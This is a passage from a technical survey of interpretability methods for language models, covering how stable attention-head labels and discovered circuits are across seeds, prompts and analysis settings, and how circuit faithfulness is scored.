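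A head can also have a second function that its label omits. One head in Pythia 410M scored 287 for attention to the first token and 124 for induction, so its label was "first token". When Xu removed this head alone, the model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell by half. Labels can also depend on where in the text the researcher measures them. In a GPT-2-sized model, Xu repeated the labelling at five positions, and 2 of the 9 "previous token" labels changed.

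"First token" is often the most common label. In the three largest models Xu tested, 54 to 78% of heads received it. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the first token carries little meaning, and that heads which attend to it may be doing nothing. This pattern, known as an attention sink, also makes heads with different functions look alike.

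### Stability across retrained networks

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models with the same architecture and training data learn the same attention heads when trained from different seeds. They used 26 small set-ups, training 50 networks for each of the 24 with two, four or eight layers, and five networks for each of two versions of GPT-2 small. They compared attention patterns because these are defined over the prompt's tokens, which are the same for every network, whereas activations may use different coordinates.

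Their stability score takes four steps:

1. Choose a head in one network and a head in the same layer of another. Give both networks the same prompt, write each head's attention weights as one long list, and compute the cosine similarity of the lists.
2. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do this for every head in that layer of the second network, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with all the other networks and average the results.

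In an eight-layer network with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Deeper networks generally had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers, and in networks with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was near the middle. When Bali and colleagues allowed heads to match with heads in other layers, most of the best matches were still in the same layer, but the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out across layers.

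The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights in training, substantially affected how stable heads were. Bali and colleagues trained half of the set-ups with Adam and half with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW made heads more stable in the deeper networks and in all those without MLPs, and networks trained with either optimiser predicted text about equally well. This fits their finding that layers with larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) tend to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was between −0.03 and −0.84 in the eight-layer set-ups. It was −1 in seven of the eight two-layer set-ups and +1 in the other, but a correlation computed from two layers can only be −1 or +1.

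Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the network predicted text. In later layers, removing unstable heads tended to hurt prediction more, which is a concern for anyone hoping to find the same important heads in every network. But the evidence is weak because the correlations within layers were small and noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

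The residual stream appeared steadier than the heads in every set-up. The team compared residual streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks place the same prompts in a similar arrangement relative to one another, and compared heads using the cosine between their attention patterns. A score of 0.9 doesn't represent the same amount of agreement on both measures, so the size of the difference means little. Measuring the heads' outputs with CKA as well would be a fairer test.

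### What two unrelated heads would score

A stability of 0.70 sounds moderately high, but the study gives no chance level. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine can't fall below 0, and heads with nothing in common can score well above it. Three invented pairs illustrate how much this depends on the heads and on the length of the prompt:

| Pair of heads | Cosine, 5 tokens | Cosine, 50 tokens |
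|---|---|---|
| One attends to the previous token, the other to the current token | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| One attends to the previous token, the other equally to all tokens so far | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| As in the first row, but each head puts 60% of its attention on the first token | 0.81 | 0.71 |

In the middle row, the cosine for a prompt of T tokens is √(H/T), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T. For 50 tokens, H is about 4.5, so the cosine is 0.30. In the last row, nearly all of the similarity comes from the shared attention to the first token. As prompts get longer, the cosine approaches 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.69.

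So two heads with different functions could score about 0.70, the figure for layer 5, if both put 60% of their attention on the first token. The heads in that layer may not do this, because how much attention heads put on the first token varies between models. In the GPT-2-sized model that Xu tested, only about 20% of heads had the first-token label. The third step of the stability score keeps the best of 8 or 16 candidates, which further raises the score expected by chance. Bali and colleagues noticed this effect when they allowed matches from any layer and the scores rose slightly.

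A changing chance level may also explain part of the drop in stability with longer prompts. Stability fell sharply as the team lengthened its prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attributed to more varied interactions between tokens. But the similarity of unrelated heads also falls with length in all three rows, so some of the decline could occur even if the heads matched equally well at every length.

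The closest thing to a baseline in the study is a measure of how much each head resembles the others in its own layer. The resemblance was greatest in the early and late layers, where stability was also highest. In such a layer, a head can find a close match in another network even if the two have different jobs. One possible correction is:

corrected stability = (stability − chance) / (1 − chance)

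Suppose an early layer has a stability of 0.95 and a chance level of 0.90, while a middle layer has 0.70 and 0.30. Corrected for chance, their stabilities are 0.50 and 0.57, so the middle layer is slightly more stable. Without the real chance levels, readers can't tell whether the published dip would remain after this correction. Researchers could estimate chance by finding each head's best match among the other heads in its own layer, or by using networks with random weights.

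### When two heads count as the same

Attention patterns are only one basis for saying that two networks have "the same" head. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five, called axes of correspondence:

- **Function:** the heads meet the same definition of a job, wherever they are.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
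- **Development:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in similar ways. For example, induction heads depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats having the same function as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same, and uses the other axes to describe how far the similarity extends. The claim that a model has induction heads may hold for every seed on the first axis but fail on the second.

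To try out the scheme, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds for each. Trott scored each head by its average attention to the preceding token and tracked the highest-scoring head at 16 points in training. In all 36 networks, strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. It tended to start earlier, rise faster and peak higher in larger models.

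Trott also correlated the training curves of different networks. The correlations averaged 0.99 for networks of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise steeply and level off will correlate strongly. The shared timing is better evidence, though it is approximate because few of the 16 points come after step 1,000.

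The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and positions had little in common between models of different sizes. Trott measured only where heads attended, so the study can't show whether these heads did the same job. It does show that how consistent heads appear can depend on whether their development or their position is measured.

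Xu found that the positions of the selected heads differed more between seeds on a harder task. Six networks with 51 million parameters learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text, and Xu's method selected a different group of four to six heads in each. With one seed, the four selected heads were all in the first layer, and removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. With another, the selected heads were in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

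Xu then removed each group's counterparts from the other network. Removing the late heads barely affected the first network, but removing the four first-layer heads from the second network cut its accuracy to 25%, a slightly larger drop than removing its own selected group caused. Xu concludes that both networks use these four heads. The control doesn't support that conclusion, because it removed random heads from the last two layers, not the first. Removing any four first-layer heads might have done similar damage, and since the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, there is no particular reason to expect the same four to matter in both networks.

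### One random control and eight more

Removing heads always changes a model somewhat, so researchers compare the selected heads with randomly chosen ones from the same layers. The random choice also depends on a seed, and a single draw can be misleading.

In one test, Xu removed the 11 heads in Pythia 1B whose induction score was at least 10. Accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell from 4.05% to zero. Xu had also removed an equal number of random heads per layer, drawn with seed 123, and accuracy had risen to 36.05%, about nine times the baseline. That result would suggest that these layers contain heads that strongly suppress induction. Xu then repeated the control with eight other seeds on each of three models:

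| Model | Nothing removed | Seed 123 | Mean of eight other seeds | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

For Pythia 1B, the original control was higher than all eight new ones. The new controls had a standard deviation of 8.20 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval for their mean runs from 1% to 15%. That interval includes 4.05%, so the eight new draws don't clearly show that random removal changes accuracy on average. Some individual draws plainly change it, and Xu couldn't find a consistent reason.

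The choice of seed also affects how special the selected heads appear. Accuracy was 36 points lower with the selected heads than with the random heads from seed 123, but 8 points lower than the average for the other eight seeds. The selected heads lowered accuracy more than any of the nine random groups did, but nine controls are too few for a p-value below 0.10 by the formula given earlier.

Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed enough when the effect is small. But one seed can't show how much the effect varies between seeds. One of the random groups in Pythia 1B could easily have left accuracy near 4%, and a researcher following this rule would have stopped after that one seed. It is safer to run several controls before looking at the size of the effect.

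### What the different measures can tell us

Even with good controls, "this head does this job" can mean several things. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. For example, the English word "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. The first meaning is that a head attends from the pronoun to that noun. The second is that this attention is necessary, meaning that accuracy falls when researchers reduce it to 1%. The third is that the attention is beneficial, meaning that accuracy rises when they increase it to 99%. Maka and colleagues found that a head's average attention to such words doesn't necessarily correlate with the model's performance, so a heat map alone doesn't reliably show which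 heads help.

Trying every head and every kind of word pair takes thousands of runs, so the team used gradients to predict which increases in attention would help. They scored the predictions by average precision, which is 1 if all the helpful cases rank first and roughly equal to the share of helpful cases if the ranking is random. Their best general version, which used the gradient of the gap between the right and wrong words, scored between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven tests on four models. Using the gradient of the right word's probability alone gave a score below 0.04 in six of the seven tests. Describing a measure as "agreement with gradients" is therefore incomplete without specifying which gradient was used.

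The drop in accuracy after ablation, or removing a head, doesn't show which job that head does. In Pythia 1B, removing eight previous-token heads reduced induction accuracy to zero, although none of them was among the induction heads that Xu had identified at the stricter threshold of 50. Induction heads need information from previous-token heads, so removing either group breaks the behaviour. Ablation can also understate a head's contribution when backup heads take over its work, as with the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small.

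In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) applied a more demanding series of tests to heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen, removing a group of five heads damaged arithmetic with clock times much more than other tasks, and the type of task could be read from their activations. Restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Given these results, many researchers would say that the head selects the operation, such as addition.

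Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, this should have made the model more likely to answer with the sum. The sum's log-probability rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt, so the effect wasn't specific to addition. None of the heads Quirke tested this way cleanly transferred a computation.

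Some head may still carry such an instruction despite these failures. Quirke's method recovered a known task signal in Qwen when the prompt left the task open, but the same signal couldn't override an explicit instruction. The method overrode the instruction in one of three small networks trained for the purpose from different random seeds, and the other two hadn't formed a strong signal to test. The results show that a head can pass three common tests and still fail the fourth.

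The main measures answer different questions:

| Measure | What a high value shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern similarity | Two heads attend to similar places | Whether they copy the same information, and how similar unrelated heads would be |
| Head-detection score | A head attends to a chosen kind of token | Whether the model needs this, and what else the head does |
| Ablation effect | The model does worse without the head | Which job the head does |
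| Agreement with gradients | Two methods rank words or heads similarly | Which method is right when they differ |

A head could score high on one measure and low on another without contradiction. For example, an inactive head that always attends to the first token would have a very stable pattern but little effect when removed.

No shared benchmark for attention-analysis tools appears to exist as of December 2026. According to Quirke, the field has no agreed procedure for validating the usual combination of probes, patching and ablation. Existing comparisons cover narrower questions. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compare 12 scores for detecting inactive heads. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for ranking heads and MLPs on circuit tasks, which tests whether a method finds important components but not whether it describes their attention correctly.

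Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all 1,210 of their networks, which provide some of the material for a benchmark. Other researchers could use them to calculate the missing chance levels and test whether heads with similar patterns also have similar effects when removed.

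## How far discovered circuits change with data and settings

Automated circuit-finding tools return different circuits when researchers change the prompts or the settings. Sometimes the circuits differ by only a few borderline edges (connections from one component's output to another's input), and sometimes they have almost nothing in common. Researchers disagree about whether such circuits are rival explanations of the model or interchangeable versions of one explanation.

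### From edge scores to a circuit

Most automated methods find a circuit in three steps:

1. Score every edge on every prompt. The exact score comes from activation patching, with the replacement taken from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names.
2. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
3. Keep the edges with the largest averages, up to a chosen number or above a chosen threshold, and discard the rest.

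Scoring edges exactly takes two model runs per edge for each prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and 1,000 prompts. Most researchers therefore estimate the scores with edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that activation. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the original.

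*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much these scores vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. The researchers used the indirect object task and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often about half the mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean.

Averages can still be reliable when individual scores vary this much, because their error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one, but not to rank edges with nearly equal scores. The cut in the third step then keeps or drops each edge entirely, so small errors can change which edges are in the circuit. If the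 edges ranked 150th to 250th have averages within a few percent of each other, a 200-edge circuit will contain a different selection of them for each new sample of prompts, even though their scores barely change.

### New samples of prompts

The resampling experiment described earlier used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them tuned to follow instructions. The mean Jaccard overlap was 0.56 with resampled prompts, 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges.

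The results below also include circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Model and task | Overlap, resampled | Overlap, fresh data | Overlap, paraphrased | Error, resampled | Error, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
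| Llama-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested | 0.75 | 0.74 |

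The averages for resampling and paraphrasing cover different tasks. In the five rows with all three tests, the mean overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap is wider than in the overall averages.

The researchers take this as a sign that the mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts' meaning and wording. But a fresh dataset also contains a new random sample of prompts, so it should change the circuit at least as much as resampling does, if the datasets are equally large. Some other difference between the experiments probably explains the result. On the indirect object task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts after resampling but on only 15% with fresh data, so the resampled circuits were much worse as well as more variable.

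A circuit can be stable and still reproduce the full model's answers poorly. Llama's verb-agreement circuits overlapped by 0.66 to 0.80, yet gave a different answer from the full model on at least 74% of prompts.

The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Only one of the eight rows meets this standard, the one where GPT-2 small produced the same circuit every time. The overlap threshold is harder for small circuits to meet, because two six-edge circuits that differ by one edge overlap by only 5/7, or 0.71. Current practice falls well short of 100 resamples. The validation studies for *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, normally use three.

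### Changing one setting at a time

Settings that researchers may not think worth reporting can change a circuit more than new data does. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* compared the circuits found in Llama-Instruct under seven combinations of settings, using the same data. On the Greater-Than task, the most typical circuit had 28 edges, and one combination produced a 10-edge circuit whose overlap with it was 0.086.

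That overlap corresponds to three shared edges. It is low partly because the circuits differ in size, since a 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 28-edge one by more than 0.36. The two combinations also used different replacement activations, and one combined the scores by sum while the other used the median. Changing only the replacement activations gave a 16-edge circuit that lay entirely inside the 28-edge one. Switching from the sum to the median must then have removed at least 13 of those 16 edges and added at least seven others, because the 10-edge circuit shares only three edges with the 28-edge one.

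All three circuits had an error of about 0.20, so they were equally good by that measure. The indirect object circuits in the same comparison were equally unstable but had errors of 0.69 to 0.82. Disagreement between circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour is weak evidence of how the model works.

The circuits found in GPT-2 small also changed with the amount of random noise the researchers added to the embeddings to corrupt the prompts. The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2. The researchers recommend reporting results over a range of corruptions.

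### Which variation researchers can reduce

Some of the instability is sampling error. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in vision transformers became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew.

A better scoring formula can also help. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient, even if the activation changes only where the gradient is high. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path between two prompts, while its gradient is 2, and then stays at 1 while its gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 1, for a score of 1. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, which gives 2, the amount this activation actually moved the output. On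 four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

Some differences between circuits come from the model itself, so more prompts and better scores don't remove them. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small's verb-agreement task, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. This is consistent with the high overlap under paraphrasing, because those circuits were averages over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

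Wu and colleagues consider a third kind of variation, extreme faithfulness scores on individual prompts, mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's response to a change of prompt divided by the full model's response, so it can be extreme when the full model barely responds. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21 instead of the ideal 1, though the two responses differ by only 0.2. They found that the worst scores usually came from small denominators like this.

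Another approach keeps only the edges or components that recur across many runs. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the pruning thresholds and keeps the edges that survive every setting. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats discovery under 1,000 random deletions and leaves out components selected less often than a required rate. Across 40 seeds and 100 classes of images, its circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. The paper describes this stability as built in, because borderline components never enter the circuit.

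A filter in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) keeps edges whose scores have a consistent sign across τ resampled datasets. It computes this interval for each edge:

mean score ± 1.96 × standard deviation across resamples / √τ

The standard deviation across resamples already estimates the score's sampling error, so dividing it by √τ makes the interval too narrow. The interval also keeps shrinking as researchers add resamples, even without new prompts, so almost any edge with a non-zero average would eventually seem reliable.

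A circuit's exact edges matter little for some uses. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Across two samples of prompts, the circuits' edges overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 because each vector averages over many features.

### A grid of defensible settings

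Two auditors who examine the same system should reach the same conclusion, so a useful average is not enough for an audit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether circuits could supply that kind of evidence, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object task.

Mahale preregistered an analysis that crossed seven choices: the discovery objective, the edge ablation method, the source of corrupted activations, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the seed. Every option came from a published implementation. All runs with one of the seven discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a result.

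A fixed program converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly uses (early, middle or late) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of combinations that lead to a given statement, N is the total, and the sum runs over all statements. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1% of results) described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

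The median overlap between circuits was 4%, partly because the circuits differed so much in size. They ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 10,000-edge one by more than 0.1%. Based on the published counts for each size, size differences alone prevented about 47% of all pairs from overlapping by more than 4%.

Size also accounts for much of the flip rate. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the rate fell to 27.5%, and removing size from the statement as well left it at 27.1%. Both figures exceed the 20% threshold set in advance, but they are averages across sizes with very different results. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, every circuit led to the same statement, while at each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs led to different statements.

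### Why the metric matters more than the seed

Mahale next calculated the flip rate among combinations that shared one setting:

| Setting held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted activations | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The seed only determines which prompts of the same kind the analysis uses, whereas the metric defines what counts as a good enough circuit. With the comprehensiveness metric, which is based on the damage from removing the circuit, 3,947 of 3,960 combinations produced a circuit. With the sufficiency metric, which is based on how well the circuit works alone, only 877 did. Changing the metric therefore changes which circuits enter the comparison.

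The tiny effect of the seed is consistent with the instability under resampling. Two combinations with the same seed can still differ in six other settings, so fixing the seed removes little of the total variation. The statements are also so coarse that many of a circuit's edges could change without altering its description.

The ablation method and the source of corrupted activations jointly accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, but the table only shows results for fixing one of them at a time. Since size matters so much to the flip rate, a standard procedure that fixed both might help considerably more than fixing either one alone.

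Mahale also compared the results with random circuits of the same sizes. Over the whole grid, the random circuits seemed more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7%, because a random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs in the model and so always leads to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, however, the random ones flipped more often on average (42.3% against 27.5% for discovered circuits). This difference comes from the small circuits. At 10 edges, random circuits were scattered across the network and disagreed 73% of the time, compared with 45% for discovered circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits were more consistent.

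### The filability rule

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a statement is consistent enough to submit to a regulator. The provider lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and runs the whole grid. The statement is "filable" at tolerance α if:

share of results with the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the results must agree. Agreement was 41.1% for the main statement and 72.9% for the vaguest version, which had only two possible statements, so both failed.

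The rule doesn't require a regulator to decide which settings are correct, but it measures only agreement, which is easy to get with a vague statement or a short list of settings. In Mahale's data, every circuit of 5,000 edges or more leads to the same statement, so a provider who used only those circuits would get a perfect score. Random circuits of that size would pass too, so the provider should also have to show that random circuits fail.

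The study covers one model, one task and the options in one software library. Mahale preregistered a smaller grid on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the study appeared in August 2026.

### Different edges, similar performance

The instability would matter much less if the different circuits did the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by changing the input words while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model then had to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control set that mixed the bands.

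The ACDC algorithm finds a circuit by removing each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Running it once for each combination of five Pythia models, five conditions and three samples of prompts gave 75 circuits. Every circuit did better than 100 random circuits of the same size. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

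Average overlap between circuits from different bands was as low as 0.37 in the largest model. To test whether this meant that the model processes rare and common words differently, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. Specialised edges should have helped mainly on that band, but these helped 81 to 97% as much on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random edges did almost nothing.

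The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to match the full circuit. In the largest model they reached only 14% of its accuracy, so methods that keep only edges found in every condition may discard ones the circuit needs. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. It proves that, under certain assumptions, one task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. Under these assumptions, the output is approximately a sum of many edges' contributions, so different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same total. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, small differences between the totals won't change the answer.

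Circuits found on words in one frequency band worked well but not perfectly on words in other bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rarer words, about 11 points below the circuits found on those rarer words. Circuits found on rarer words transferred better to more common words, probably because they were larger.

The researchers also checked whether their tests could detect a real difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules, and in six of those, separate ablations showed that copying depended on attention heads and recall depended on MLPs. The tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and the edges specific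 to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This positive control makes the main result more convincing, although the separation in these networks was much cleaner than it may be in a large language model.

A smaller experiment on verb agreement gave similar results. Edges specific to one band helped 94 to 99% as much on other bands as on their own, and only one of the five models had a statistically significant advantage on the band its circuits came from.

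### Keeping edges or whole components

How well a circuit appears to work also depends on which edges, or connections between components, researchers keep when they test it. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the algorithm selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If the algorithm selects one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation keeps the other 99 as well.

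In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges common to all five conditions scored 12% in the largest model at edge level and about 97% at source level. This 85-point difference was the largest of the five, and the smallest was 22 points. These figures are for the common edges only. Complete circuits in the largest model already averaged 88% at edge level, so source-level testing has far less room to inflate their scores. Wang and colleagues' test of their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small was lenient in the same way as the source-level test, because it kept each head's whole output.

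Circuits made of whole components tend to look more stable, but they are less specific to their task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that such circuits were highly consistent within a task. However, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent.

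### Why the two studies disagree

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that different circuits are functionally interchangeable, while Mahale concludes that they are not. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a word, verb agreement | Indirect object identification |
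| Algorithm | Mainly ACDC | Mainly versions of EAP |
| What varies | Word frequency and sample | Seven analytic choices |
| Circuit accuracy | 80 to 97% above 70M parameters (copying) | 51 to 95%, depending on size |
| Test of function | Accuracy on other conditions | Same prompts right and wrong |

Mahale's conclusion rests on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

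kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits that are each right on 60% of prompts would agree on 52% of them even if their errors were unrelated. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right gives almost no information about which ones another got right.

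The other study also reports kappa, and its values are nearly as low. In models with more than 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples, but two circuits that are each 92% accurate would agree on about 85% by chance. Kappa was 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and close to zero for circuits from the same band. Yet those same-band circuits scored almost the same on each other's test data as on their own.

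The studies differ mainly in how they interpret the one measure they share. A kappa near zero can't prove that two circuits use different mechanisms, because it also occurs between circuits that transfer almost perfectly. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that they use the same mechanism either, since circuits that closely reproduced the same computation should also tend to fail on the same difficult prompts. Some of the failures could be noise, though, because the edges outside a circuit carry activations from a corrupted prompt, which may tip a close decision either way.

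The quality of the circuits probably explains more of the conflict. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges, and circuits at the low end of the size range were about 51% accurate, compared with 99.3% for the full GPT-2 small. Circuits that fail on half the prompts are poor evidence about whether good circuits are interchangeable. The algorithm may contribute to the low accuracy. On the copying task, in models with more than 70 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits reached only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size reached 79 to 99%.

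The evidence for interchangeability is therefore stronger, but it covers a narrow range of changes because the copying prompts always had the same structure. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the variants of a task differed in features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and only 43 of 136 pairs of EAP-IG circuits were faithful on each other's variant. The mechanism may change with the template but not with the words that fill it.

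### An experiment that could decide

Pythia-160m would suit a direct test because both *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and Mahale's planned replication include it. Researchers could run ACDC and EAP-IG on the copying and indirect object tasks, using Mahale's range of settings. They would then keep only circuits that reach, say, 90% of the full model's accuracy at edge level, and compare circuits of similar size.

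Researchers would run every circuit on the same new prompts, with the same corrupted activations on the excluded edges. They could then correlate how strongly the circuits favor the correct word across prompts, which would use far more information than recording only whether each answer was right. They would also need to test each circuit twice with different corrupted prompts, because if a circuit's two sets of results barely correlate with each other, a low correlation between two circuits doesn't show that they differ.

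If accurate circuits correlate with each other about as well as with themselves, and transfer across settings, then the differences between their edges are mostly due to arbitrariness in how the algorithm selects edges. If each circuit consistently succeeds on different prompts from the others, then the circuits capture different parts of what the model does.

A further ablation could show whether the model has several independent routes to the answer. Researchers would remove the edges found in only one of two circuits and check whether the full model still works through the other. The results of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* don't settle this question, because they fit equally well with a single mechanism that many different sets of edges can approximate.

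## Scoring tools that locate behaviour inside a model

"Localisation" has two meanings in interpretability research. It can mean finding the part of an input that influenced the model's output, such as the pixels that show a dog, or finding the part of the network that produced a behaviour, as circuit discovery does.

To score tools that locate the important parts of an input, researchers often compare a saliency map with a box that a person drew around the object, and divide the area the two share by the total area they cover. The score measures agreement with the person. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A correct map would highlight the water and score badly, while a map that outlined the main object would score well without revealing anything about the classifier.

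In a deletion test, researchers blank out the highest-ranked pixels and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. However, a photograph with a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the patch itself may lower confidence. Tests of circuits have the same problem, because the score depends on what researchers substitute for the parts they remove.

### The faithfulness score

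Researchers usually score a circuit on the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. If m stands for the average logit difference, then:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

The empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

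Consider an invented network with two components whose contributions to the logit difference add up. On the Mary sentence, component A contributes 3 because John's name occurs twice, and component B contributes 1 because of the sentence's wording. The full model therefore scores 4. The proposed circuit is A alone, and there are three common ways to ablate the rest:

- Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0.
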